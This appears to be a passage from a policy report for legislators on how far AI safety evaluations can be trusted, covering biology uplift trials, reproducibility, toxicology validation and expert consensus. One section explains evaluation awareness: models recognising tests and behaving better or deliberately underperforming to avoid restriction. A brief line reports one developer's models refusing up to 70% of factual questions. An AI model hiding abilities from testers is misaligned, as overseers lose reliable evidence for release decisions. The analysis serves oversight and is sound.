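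Barnett and Thiergart think developers could sometimes justify the assumptions when the risk is misuse by people. Testers can give themselves advantages the public won't have, such as a version of the model without safety training and the right to train it further. If testers still can't get dangerous help from it, ordinary users probably can't either. Barnett and Thiergart see no equivalent argument for a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, since it could find a route that no human would think of and that requires none of the skills the testers checked.

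The problem is worse when a test is supposed to warn about the next model. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this use. The most fragile is that a milder ability always appears before the dangerous one, early enough for testers to notice it and stop. A law that lets companies keep training until a warning sign appears depends on this assumption, but nobody has a method for predicting how large the gap between the two abilities will be, or even for showing that there will be one.

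### From a biology exam to the laboratory

In the virus example, the claim is about what an untrained person could do with the model, but the cheapest available test is a written biology exam taken by the model alone. To support the claim with the exam, an official has to accept all the inferences in this table.

| Inference | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|
| The exam covers the knowledge the job requires | Its questions may be the ones that were easiest to write and mark |
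| A model that does well on the exam gives a novice good advice | The novice may ask the wrong question or miss an error in the answer |
| A novice with good advice can do the work by hand | The work may depend on practice |
| Success at separate steps means success at the whole project | The person must also buy materials, equip a laboratory and join the steps together |
| Success with a harmless virus means success with a dangerous one | The dangerous virus may be harder to make or handle |
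| The result holds for models now on sale | Newer models may give better advice |

A general science exam such as GPQA mostly tests knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test goes further, with 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test. Novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own.

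The gap between 28% and 55% makes it harder to choose a test. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern across their other question sets, where models alone often beat the novices using them. Testing a model alone shows how much help it could offer, but the people in a study may not get all of that help from it. If the law is about novices, testing novices with the model comes closer to measuring the danger the law addresses. But novices improve with practice, so the results could understate what they would manage later.

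The trial by Hong and colleagues directly tested the inferences about advice and handiwork. In it, 5.2% of participants with AI finished, compared with 6.6% of those without, which surprised many experts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the trial. Hong and colleagues report that the forecast was 27% with AI and 12% without, so respondents expected AI to more than double the success rate.

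AI did seem to help with some of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. But both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, and the AI users lost some faith in the models over the weeks.

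Why the models didn't do more matters for the law, because different explanations lead to different predictions about newer models. One explanation is that bench work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, points out that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to move a liquid correctly with a pipette, and argues that instructions were never the hard part of making a weapon. If so, better chatbots would make weapons easier to build only slowly.

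The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues found that the models often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the DNA assembly task. More than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, a task that was supposed to need a mentor, which also suggests that tacit knowledge doesn't explain everything. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans analyzed the participants' conversations with the models and concluded that incorrect advice was frequent and that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also show a 2026 model recommending the right DNA fragments and assembly method where a mid-2025 model got both wrong.

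If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's reassuring result is quickly going out of date. Rodriguez works with SecureBio, which also wrote the Virology Capabilities Test and so has some interest in how people read the trial. Only a laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model would show whether better advice helps them succeed more often, and no comparable trial seems to have been published. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relies on the same two studies from February and concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for work on a computer than for work in a laboratory.

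The first trial took four people more than a year of concentrated work, which explains the lack of a second better than money does. Righetti puts the first trial's cost at $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives for one well-known written biology benchmark. He proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each new model. He limits this proposal to models whose release a company can in some sense reverse, for instance by tightening safeguards later.

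### What a wide interval means

The trial's numbers are easy to misuse because they don't show whether AI raised or lowered the success rate. In the main comparison, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8% against 6.6%.

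The pooled analysis used more of the data and gave an estimate of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 85% that AI helped at all. If 20 out of 100 novices can complete a task with the internet alone, the best guess is that 28 would complete it with AI, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 52.

The interval includes both a doubling and a small decrease, so a legislator can't conclude that AI helps novices or that it doesn't. But the trial does make very large effects unlikely, such as mid-2025 models making novices ten times as likely to succeed at tasks like these.

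The interval also doesn't account for most of the doubts in the table. It reflects chance and the differences among participants and tasks, but not how well a harmless virus stands in for a dangerous one, or how results might differ between laboratories, since there was only one. More participants would narrow the interval without resolving these doubts. The team also chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people finished, which is a reason for some caution, although other versions of the statistical model gave similar overall estimates.

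### When a model shows less than it can do

Poor elicitation and evaluation awareness can both make a dangerous model look harmless. Testers can raise a model's result by rewording requests, giving it tools, letting it make several attempts, connecting it to other software or training it further. Hong and colleagues switched off the filters that block dangerous biology questions, so refusals were less of an obstacle for their participants than they would be for the public. Even so, people who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, and the team suspects that using the models well takes skill that the participants never acquired. Righetti adds that outsiders may need months to build good tools on top of a new model. A fair test at release could therefore understate how much the same model will help people a year later.

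Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues list it among the reasons that testing before release has become harder. Test scenarios are often tidier than real life, with all the relevant facts in one place and an obvious temptation to misbehave, and some closely resemble published tests in the model's training data. A model that picks up on these differences may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse at a task that would get it restricted. It may also behave better in tests without anything like a plan, if developers rewarded good behaviour mostly in situations that looked like tests.

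A model that recognises tests can seem much safer than it is. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model would do something harmful in 10% of real situations of a certain kind, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will then see harm in only 2% of scenarios on average. If they run 50 scenarios, they have about a 36% chance of seeing no harm. If the model behaved the same way in tests as in use, that chance would be about 0.5%.

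The example also shows why officials need testers to measure both how often a model recognises a test and whether its behaviour changes when it does. A model might recognise most tests and behave the same anyway, in which case the results are still valid.

Evaluation awareness weakens a pass much more than a fail, because a model can hide an ability it has but can't fake one it lacks. A model that breaks into a secured computer during a test has shown that it can. If it doesn't break in, the testers can't be sure whether it was unable to, whether they prompted it badly or whether it held back. A fail can still mislead if the model memorised the answers to an exam, or if the exam is much easier than the real task. In a test of behaviour, a model may also do something outrageous because the scenario is so artificial that it reads like fiction. Testers can usually investigate these doubts about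 what a fail means for the real world by running a fresh or more realistic test, but it is much harder to find out why a model didn't do something.

### Large dangers and imperfect tests

Supporters of early mandates can rightly reply that an imprecise test can still detect a large effect. The laboratory trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success, but it had about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have meant that roughly 17% of the AI group finished. If 30% had finished, or about 23 people compared with five in the other group, the difference would have been obvious. A legislator who mainly fears a sudden leap in what novices can do might reasonably accept a test that can't reliably detect small changes.

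This only works if the danger would show up on the test. A large trial of novices could miss the danger from a model that did little for beginners but made trained biologists far more dangerous. Testers would also miss a danger, however large, if they had never thought of the way it would arise.

The test must also have room for the result to change. For some years, biology exams were useful, though imperfect, because models did worse than experts and developers could cite the scores as a sign that their models wouldn't be much help to an attacker. As Righetti explains, models now outscore experts on most of these exams, so a developer can no longer use them to rule out the danger. A high score could mean that a model is a serious threat or only that it is a good source of facts.

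Finally, the test's errors must not grow with the danger. Too few participants or a clumsy scoring rule will blur a large effect about as much as a small one, so the large one still stands out. But when a model hides its abilities, the error can grow with the danger, because a more capable model will probably be better at recognising a test and underperforming convincingly. When testers measure how much a model helps novices, they can partly avoid this problem by using a version they have trained to cooperate. When they test whether a model might act on its own, the most dangerous model could be the most likely to pass, so the argument that large dangers are easy to see no longer holds.

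### Making developers state their assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to expose these weaknesses. Any developer that uses evaluations to argue that a model is safe would have to publish its assumptions and justify each one. Outside experts would review the justifications, and the developer could withhold details that would help attackers. Salaudeen and colleagues make a milder proposal. Before deploying AI in critical areas such as healthcare, companies would have to state which claims their evaluations support and why the evaluations are valid evidence for those claims.

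The obvious objection is that few developers could meet Barnett and Thiergart's demand today. Barnett and Thiergart more or less agree, writing that many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified, especially for models acting on their own and for forecasts about future models. If developers only had to publish their justifications, weak ones would merely be embarrassing. But Barnett and Thiergart also propose that regulators could halt development if the justifications are inadequate, and that high-risk systems should go ahead only if the assumptions hold with very high probability. Taken literally, these proposals would stop most frontier development until the science improved.

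Some people would welcome a pause, and they may be right about the risk. But a legislature that wants a pause should debate it openly rather than end up with one by passing a paperwork rule that nobody could satisfy.

The publication duty is much easier to defend by itself. For the virus claim, a developer could already provide much of the list. It could say which routes to harm it considered and which experts it asked, cite the laboratory trial on how exam scores relate to bench work, and describe how it removed safeguards and trained its testers. It would have to admit that the trial used mid-2025 models and that nobody has run a similar one with experts. None of this requires settled science, and an official would learn more from it than from a score.

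Companies might copy one another's lists until the wording meant nothing, as often happens with legal disclosures. The outside review is supposed to prevent this, but it needs reviewers who know the subject and are free to say that a justification is poor. Barnett and Thiergart also think developers should keep running evaluations whose assumptions they can't justify, because the results are still informative, but should not be allowed to use those results to argue that a model is safe.

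## Checking whether other teams get the same result

A review panel can find gaps in a developer's reasoning by reading its documents, but someone has to run the test again to find out whether another team would get the same result. Different ways of repeating a test catch different mistakes, so an official who hears that a result held up should ask who repeated the work and what exactly they repeated.

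### Four ways to repeat a test

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 40% on a virology exam, and the law treats 50% as dangerous. The easiest check is for the developer's own staff to rerun the exam. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the score will vary a little between runs, and a few more runs will show by how much. A rerun can also expose a one-off mistake, such as a wrong setting. But the same people will probably make the same choices again, and any bug in their code will still be there.

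Outsiders can also rerun the test with the developer's questions, code and model. They may find arithmetic errors, steps the developer forgot to write down, or bad runs it left out. If the answer key is wrong, they will repeat the same scoring errors unless someone checks the key.

Both of these are reproduction. A team attempting an independent replication would instead write its own questions and prompts, which can expose a result that depended on the first team's questions or on how hard that team tried to elicit the model's abilities. If the two results differ, nobody knows at first which is wrong, or whether the teams measured slightly different things. The results can also agree and both be wrong if, for example, both teams assume that a model which knows the theory can guide a beginner through the physical work.

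An interlaboratory study measures how much a test's score depends on who runs the test. Several laboratories follow the same written protocol on the same model, ideally without seeing one another's results, and an organiser compares their scores. The study can't expose a fault in the protocol, because every laboratory follows it.

A result can therefore pass all of these checks and still be invalid. Ten laboratories could get the same exam score for a model without showing that the exam predicts what a novice can do at a lab bench. But if they can't agree on the score, it can't reliably predict anything else.

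### How much of a score comes from the laboratory

Statisticians describe the spread of results in an interlaboratory study with a short formula:

total variance = between-laboratory variance + within-laboratory variance

Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how widely results spread around their average. Its within-laboratory part measures how much results differ when one laboratory repeats the test. Its between-laboratory part measures how much the laboratories' results would still differ if each ran the test enough times for chance to average out.

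In an invented example, five laboratories each give the same exam to the same model four times. Their average scores are 40, 52, 45, 60 and 43, and repeated runs within a laboratory have a standard deviation of 3. The mean of the five averages is 48. Their differences from it are −8, 4, −3, 12 and −5, and the squares of these add up to 258. Dividing that sum by four, one fewer than the number of laboratories, gives a variance of 64.5. Chance variation between runs accounts for 3²/4, or 2.25, of this, because each average covers four runs. Subtracting it leaves a between-laboratory variance of 62.25. A single run in a randomly chosen laboratory has a total variance of 62.25 + 9 = 71.25, and so a standard deviation of about 8.4.

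If the legal threshold is 50, two of the laboratories would flag the model and three would pass it. Most of them could be confident in their own result. An average of four runs has a standard error of 1.5, so the laboratory that got 52 might have doubts, but the results of 40 and 60 are both more than six standard errors from the threshold, on opposite sides.

More runs at each laboratory would hardly help, because even if they eliminated random variation within each laboratory, scores from different laboratories would still have a standard deviation of about 7.9. Adding laboratories would help, but five aren't enough here, since the 95% confidence interval for their average score runs from about 38 to 58.

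A developer free to choose its laboratory would prefer the one that got 40. The FRONTIER Act would allow a similar choice, since its licensed verifiers could use different methods.

### How regulators validate toxicology tests

Chemical regulators faced this problem long before AI. They have to rely on results from laboratories they have never visited, so they validate a testing method before accepting what it shows about a new pesticide or cosmetic ingredient. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, set out the process in its 2005 Guidance Document 34, which defines validation as establishing that a method is reliable and relevant for a particular purpose. A reliable method gives similar results within and between laboratories. Relevance, which is close to validity, concerns whether the method measures something that matters for the harm in question.

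The scientists proposing a test method first state which regulatory question the method is meant to help answer and why its measurements should correlate with the harm. They write a detailed protocol, refine it in one laboratory and check that another laboratory can learn it. In the interlaboratory study that follows, typically three or more laboratories test the same reference chemicals under code numbers, without knowing which are harmful. The organisers know which are harmful from earlier animal or human data, so they can calculate how often the laboratories agree and how often they are right. Regulators decide whether to accept the method, and for which chemicals, only after independent scientists have reviewed the data. Once the OECD adopts a method as a test guideline, member countries generally have to accept one another's data from it.

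In the United States, proposed methods go to ICCVAM, a committee of federal agencies that Congress made permanent in 2000. It reviews the evidence and sends recommendations to the agencies, which have 180 days to respond and can decline a method that doesn't suit their needs.

This process is slow. The first method ICCVAM evaluated was a test for skin allergy, in which researchers apply a chemical to the ears of mice and measure how fast cells multiply in nearby lymph nodes. Researchers described the test in 1986 and compared it across laboratories in the 1990s. ICCVAM endorsed it in 1999, and the OECD adopted a guideline in 2002, sixteen years after the test was first described. People in the field often estimate that the whole process takes about a decade, and the interlaboratory study alone can take a year or more. In 2024 ICCVAM issued more flexible guidance, which ties the evidence to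 an agency's intended use and depends less on large interlaboratory studies.

A decade of validation would be too slow for deciding whether to release a particular AI model. Regulators could instead validate a protocol on older models and then apply it to new ones, as long as it still works on them, just as toxicologists don't validate a method again for every chemical.

The reference chemicals are harder to copy, because nobody has a set of models known to have helped novices make weapons and another set known not to have. Testers could make partial substitutes, for instance by training a model to hide an ability and seeing which laboratories find it. This would measure how well the laboratories detect hidden abilities, but not how dangerous a real model is.

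### The joint exercises of government institutes

AI's closest counterpart to these studies is a series of joint exercises by government institutes. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the first, a pilot in October and November 2024. Teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran three public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download.

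One test was GSM8K, a set of maths problems for schoolchildren. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. But the model scored 96.4% in the American team's test, 94.8% in the British team's and 89.9% in the Singaporean team's. When the teams compared their code and transcripts, they found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answer from the text differently. After they aligned the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

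Almost all of the 6.5-point gap between the two governments' scores therefore came from software settings. Exchanging code worked very well, but the final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Singapore corrected its code after seeing the others' scores. Toxicology laboratories work blind to avoid this. The network concluded that teams should clarify their methods beforehand, for example by registering their plans.

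Another test, SQuAD2.0, checks reading comprehension and includes questions that have no answer. The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for it. The British team measured a score of 73.3, the Singapore team 77.5, and the American team, which spent extra time on its prompts, 82.7. The standard deviation of these scores is about 4.7 points, more than ten times the error of 0.3 or 0.4 that the American and British teams reported for their own scores. None of the scores is a mistake, but if this had been a test for a dangerous ability with a threshold of 80, only the American team would have flagged the model.

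The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a second exercise, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third and largest exercise covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on its two parts, one on cybersecurity and one on fraud and leaks of private information.

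For the cybersecurity part, teams from Britain, Australia and the European Commission's AI Office agreed on a common setup and then each varied different settings, so the exercise was a better test of the settings than of whether different laboratories get the same result. They tested two openly released models, which they call Model E and Model F, on two sets of hacking puzzles, Intercode and Cybench. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect in the main analysis, but changing the puzzles had a large one. Model E solved about 68% of Intercode and about 11% of Cybench. A law that restricted any model solving half of a set of hacking puzzles would therefore restrict Model E if the test used Intercode but not if it used Cybench, however closely the laboratories' results agreed.

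The number of attempts also mattered. Each model tried every puzzle ten times, and on Intercode, Model E had both successes and failures on 49% of the puzzles and Model F on 57%. A team that ran each puzzle only once could have reported that a model couldn't solve a puzzle it often solves.

Faults in the test caused some of the failures. One puzzle's instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another required a file from the internet that the agent couldn't download, although the testers could open it in an ordinary browser. Both models failed that puzzle all ten times. A search for error messages found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. Seah and colleagues note that the models could have solved these puzzles in other ways, so the faults may not have caused every one. Still, another laboratory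 running the same files on the same kind of system would probably have got the same failures and reported that the result replicated.

Another check might have caught an inconsistency in the report. Its detailed results show Model E doing worse at high temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, but its list of key findings names Model F instead.

In the part on fraud and leaks, two language models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people then reviewed the same cases. For the French tasks, the reviewers disagreed with one AI judge on 10% of fraud cases and 20% of privacy cases, and with the other on 14% and 34%. The true rates could be higher, because the reviewers could consult the AI verdicts. If all the laboratories in a study used the same AI judge, they would share its errors and their scores would still agree.

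A report with many governments' names on it can contain very little replication. Singapore ran most of the tests on fraud and leaks, while other institutes translated tasks and reviewed results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the roles of all ten member institutes in the three published exercises and finds that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from labelling data to writing new tasks on fraud, but no document shows it running a model. Adan and colleagues can't tell whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone. They argue that an evaluator is independent only if it can choose its methods, run and repeat the tests, publish what it finds and keep doing so over time.

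The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (UK AISI, 2026), published a best-practice guide in July, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026). Shared instructions should reduce accidental differences like the ones in the maths test, but they won't reduce errors in the instructions themselves.

### What later checks have found

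In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards turned off. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than Anthropic's models did. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. The exercise was useful because a competitor has good reason to look for faults that a developer might overlook. But it wasn't a replication, because neither company repeated the tests behind the other's published safety claims. OpenAI also cautioned that each company knew its own models too well for a like-for-like comparison.

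Other checks have found faults in the tests themselves. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after software developers had screened each of its 500 programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had faulty test cases that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty test cases make a model look weaker than it is, while familiar problems make it look stronger. Because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole set, but 82 faulty problems are still more than 16% of the 500.

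FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, had a similar history. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch keeps most of the problems private so that models can't train on them, which also means fewer outsiders can look for mistakes.

Neither set is a safety test, although officials might use such scores to judge how capable a model is. Developers and researchers had run SWE-bench Verified many times before the audit. Reruns are good at catching errors in how people use a test, but someone had to read the individual problems to find errors in the test itself.

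Errors can also occur after a model finishes its tasks, when the results are calculated. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2026 METR corrected how it calculates this figure, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would reduce a five-hour horizon to four hours, which could move a model across a legal threshold without anyone testing it again.

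In June METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different scoring rule, and cautioned that the figures weren't robust. All three came from one organisation testing one model. A law that set a time horizon limit in hours would need to specify the scoring rule, or the developer and the regulator could both cite METR and disagree about whether the model was over the limit.

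The groups involved in these corrections published their mistakes, and a test may have no known errors only because nobody has audited it. It would therefore be unfair to treat the corrections as a sign that these groups are unusually careless.

### Why outsiders seldom repeat the tests

The joint exercises avoided some of the usual obstacles by using models that anyone can download. Most of the leading models are only available through their developers. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British institutes published their own evaluations. But important parts of the risk assessment were redacted, and much of the testing used Anthropic's internal methods,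 so outsiders still couldn't reproduce the main safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative kind of disclosure now available.

Outsiders also can't rerun a test on a model once its developer withdraws it, unless the developer keeps a copy available for research. Even before then, they may have trouble if the developer changes the filters or settings but keeps the same product name. Researchers who depend on a company for access or computing credits may hesitate to publish something that could end that support, even if the company never threatens them.

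Hazardous materials are another obstacle, since the details a second team needs to check a test are often the ones an attacker would want.

Rerunning a written exam takes few resources, while repeating the laboratory trial of novices would take far more. Tests of agents fall somewhere in between. In the third joint exercise, the models took so long to work through the hacking puzzles that the teams had time to try only two alternative prompts and two changes of tools.

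Developers have promised little help with replication. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, including whether third parties replicate the company's evaluations. Anthropic scored highest on this criterion with 50%, followed by OpenAI with 25%, and even these two left outside involvement to their own discretion. Scores for replicating tests of safeguards were similar, with ten of the 12 companies at 10% or less. All 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

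These scores rate what companies put in their frameworks, so a company might do more or less replication than it promises. They also rest on the researchers' judgement, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the framework they scored. But the written promises matter in California, where the state can penalise a developer under SB 53 for breaking its own framework. If a framework doesn't mention replication, the state has no replication promise to enforce.

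Academic papers may not do much better. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reviewed ten AI alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and only one person coded the papers. The measure is also a little harsh, because replications usually come after a paper is published, too late for it to cite them. But an audit or external attack could have come earlier, and none of the ten papers reported one.

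### Three levels of disclosure

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a way to check sensitive results without publishing them. They wrote it for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but legislators face much the same problem. Authors would list every safety claim in their paper with the evidence needed to check it, and state which version of the model they tested, under what conditions and with what uncertainty. Each claim would then go into one of three tiers.

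| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What they may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, model version and instructions for a rerun | Full support for the result |
| Controlled | Publication is risky but confidential review is possible | The materials to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and a public summary | Strong but qualified support |
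| Restricted | Even confidential review isn't feasible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Context only, not that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release |

The third tier is the most interesting part of the proposal. When asked for evidence, developers often say that it is too dangerous to share, and sometimes they are right. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let them withhold the evidence but not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. Reviewers could also reject authors' reasons for choosing a tier.

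For the controlled tier, they suggest a panel of five to seven people from universities, government institutes and independent testing groups. Members would serve three-year terms and step aside if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years. The panel would publish a short statement on whether the evidence supports the claim. In an invented example, it accepts a developer's claim about 2,400 dangerous prompts but notes that the AI judge's ratings differed from people's about 8% of the time, and that nobody checked whether the model detected that it was being tested. An official could learn a lot from this statement without seeing the prompts.

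However, the panel would mostly be reading. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours of work per paper, or about six to 12 hours per member. In that time, members could find a missing control or an exaggerated conclusion, and perhaps rerun some code, but they couldn't run a new test of the claim. A paper labelled "Confidentially Reviewed" would therefore usually still lack an independent replication. Vishwarupe and colleagues plan to start with at most five papers per conference, because NeurIPS doesn't yet have the secure systems and legal agreements that such reviews require.

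A company could also avoid the rule by publishing its claims on its own website instead of submitting them to a conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the prestige of peer review. That is plausible for research papers but less plausible for the safety reports that accompany a release. A legislature could close this gap by applying the tiers to those reports.

The restricted tier includes some tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, so a developer that ran the most realistic and dangerous test might get less credit than one that ran a milder test it could show to a panel. Government institutes could reduce this incentive to run milder tests if they had secure facilities and staff with clearances, because they could review, and sometimes repeat, work that a university panel couldn't safely handle.

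## Judging how far scientists agree, and on what

Legislators who can't wait for a replication often ask instead whether scientists agree. Supporters of a bill will say that experts overwhelmingly favour safety testing, and opponents will say that experts are divided. Both can be right, because experts who agree about the risk may still disagree about the test or the law.

### Agreement on the risk, the test and the policy

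*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers in later rounds. For each risk, experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming governments and companies took no new measures, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, including 21% for weapons and cyberattacks.

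These figures summarise beliefs, and a cyberattack that costs $100 billion is much easier to imagine than one that kills a million people. The experts also rated only risks within their own expertise, which may have raised the estimates if people tend to study the risks that worry them. They agreed much more that AI is dangerous than on which danger matters most. When all of them chose their three main concerns from the full list, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%.

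The survey is weaker evidence about policy. Most experts held governments and the developers of general-purpose models highly responsible for dealing with the risks. They also thought that "pragmatic" measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks to 12%. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the measures vague, so one expert may have pictured compulsory testing and another tighter controls on DNA sales. Saeri and colleagues argue that voluntary action isn't enough and that risks this large would normally lead to mandatory measures, but this is their own inference, since they didn't ask the experts to choose between policies.

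Experts strongly support testing as a practice. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 possible practices for leading developers. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that developers should evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and commission outside audits. Nobody disagreed with the evaluations, which received an average rating of 1.9 on a scale from −2 to 2. Support was weaker for notifying a government before release, which averaged 0.9, and for scrutiny by rival developers, which averaged 0.7.

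The survey dates from spring 2023. Its organisers invited people for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, so it probably included few who think the subject is overblown. It also asked what companies should do, and someone can think every developer should run these tests without wanting a legislature to choose the tests.

Agreement mostly disappears when the question is about a particular test. Bommasani (2025) notes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that there is no consensus on any biosecurity evaluation. A year later the situation seems much the same. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a new biosecurity benchmark, reports that most leading developers now run their own private evaluations and that existing benchmarks are often small or narrow. A legislator who hears that 98% of experts support evaluations can't assume that as many would support the specific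 virology exam in a bill.

Scientists also disagree about which models a law should cover. According to Bommasani, some researchers defend thresholds based on computing power, such as the 10^26 operations in several American laws and bills. Others consider computing power a poor proxy for danger, and a third group would use it only alongside other measures.

### How groups reach agreement and record dissent

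A survey adds up individual opinions. Assessment panels and standards committees instead have experts discuss a text until enough of them accept it, so the result depends on who takes part and how remaining objections are handled.

The best-known assessment in this field is the International AI Safety Report. Its rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the chair, Yoshua Bengio, the final decision on the wording. Advisory panel members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. The rules also bar policy recommendations. A later update, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), states that the panel gave only technical feedback and endorses no regulatory approach. A legislator can therefore cite the report as evidence that testing has become harder, but not as proof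 that scientists want a mandate.

The UN created its own scientific panel in 2025. The panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) calls evaluation methods "underdeveloped". The report represents a "broad consensus" of the 40 members, none of whom has to endorse every point. This lets the panel publish without settling every argument, but readers can't tell which members doubted which findings. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, and several members contributed to the safety report, so a legislator shouldn't count the two documents as independent opinions.

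Standards committees produce agreement on procedures. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies, which often send experts employed by companies. ISO defines consensus as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues, so a standard can pass without unanimity. Members who vote against a draft must give technical reasons. The committee has to consider these reasons, but the published standard doesn't include them.

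Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that AI evaluations are given the authority of technical standards without going through the process of setting one. A standard is a technical procedure that subject experts have agreed on, usually with the approval of a recognised body. A company can write a benchmark alone, publish the scores and describe it in the language of standards. Abdu and Jacobs also worry that authority passes from subject experts to AI experts. An official can check for both problems by asking who outside the company agreed to the method, and whether those people knew the subject, such as virology, or only language models.

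Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, to help researchers reach agreement. He thinks the safety report synthesises evidence well but isn't set up to create agreement where none exists. He proposes a standing working group, a special track for papers that try to resolve disagreements, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after. One of the first subjects could be which evaluations are valid and reliable enough to count as the "state of the art" that European law requires.

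His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where scientists look for agreement through repeated discussion instead of voting. If they can't agree, they describe their uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities and may set out competing interpretations. Governments edit the summary line by line, but scientists can veto changes that misstate the science.

| Process | Who takes part | How it records dissent | How long it takes |
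|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts; advisers nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD | Footnote or appendix | A little over a year per report, with shorter updates |
| UN scientific panel | 40 members serving in a personal capacity | General notice that members needn't endorse every point | Created in 2025; first report in July 2026 |
| ISO committee | National standards bodies | Votes and comments within the committee | Typically about three years |
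| IPCC | Scientists nominated by governments and organisations | Calibrated terms, competing interpretations and attached comments | About six years per full report |
| NeurIPS, as Bommasani proposes | AI researchers | Debates and surveys | Yearly conference, with a working group in between |

NeurIPS would be faster than ISO and include many more researchers, with over 16,000 people attending in person in 2024. But few of them are virologists, and whether an exam predicts success in the laboratory is largely a question for people who work in one. Big technology companies also employ or fund many of the participants. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage these conflicts of interest with rules like those it uses for reviewing papers.

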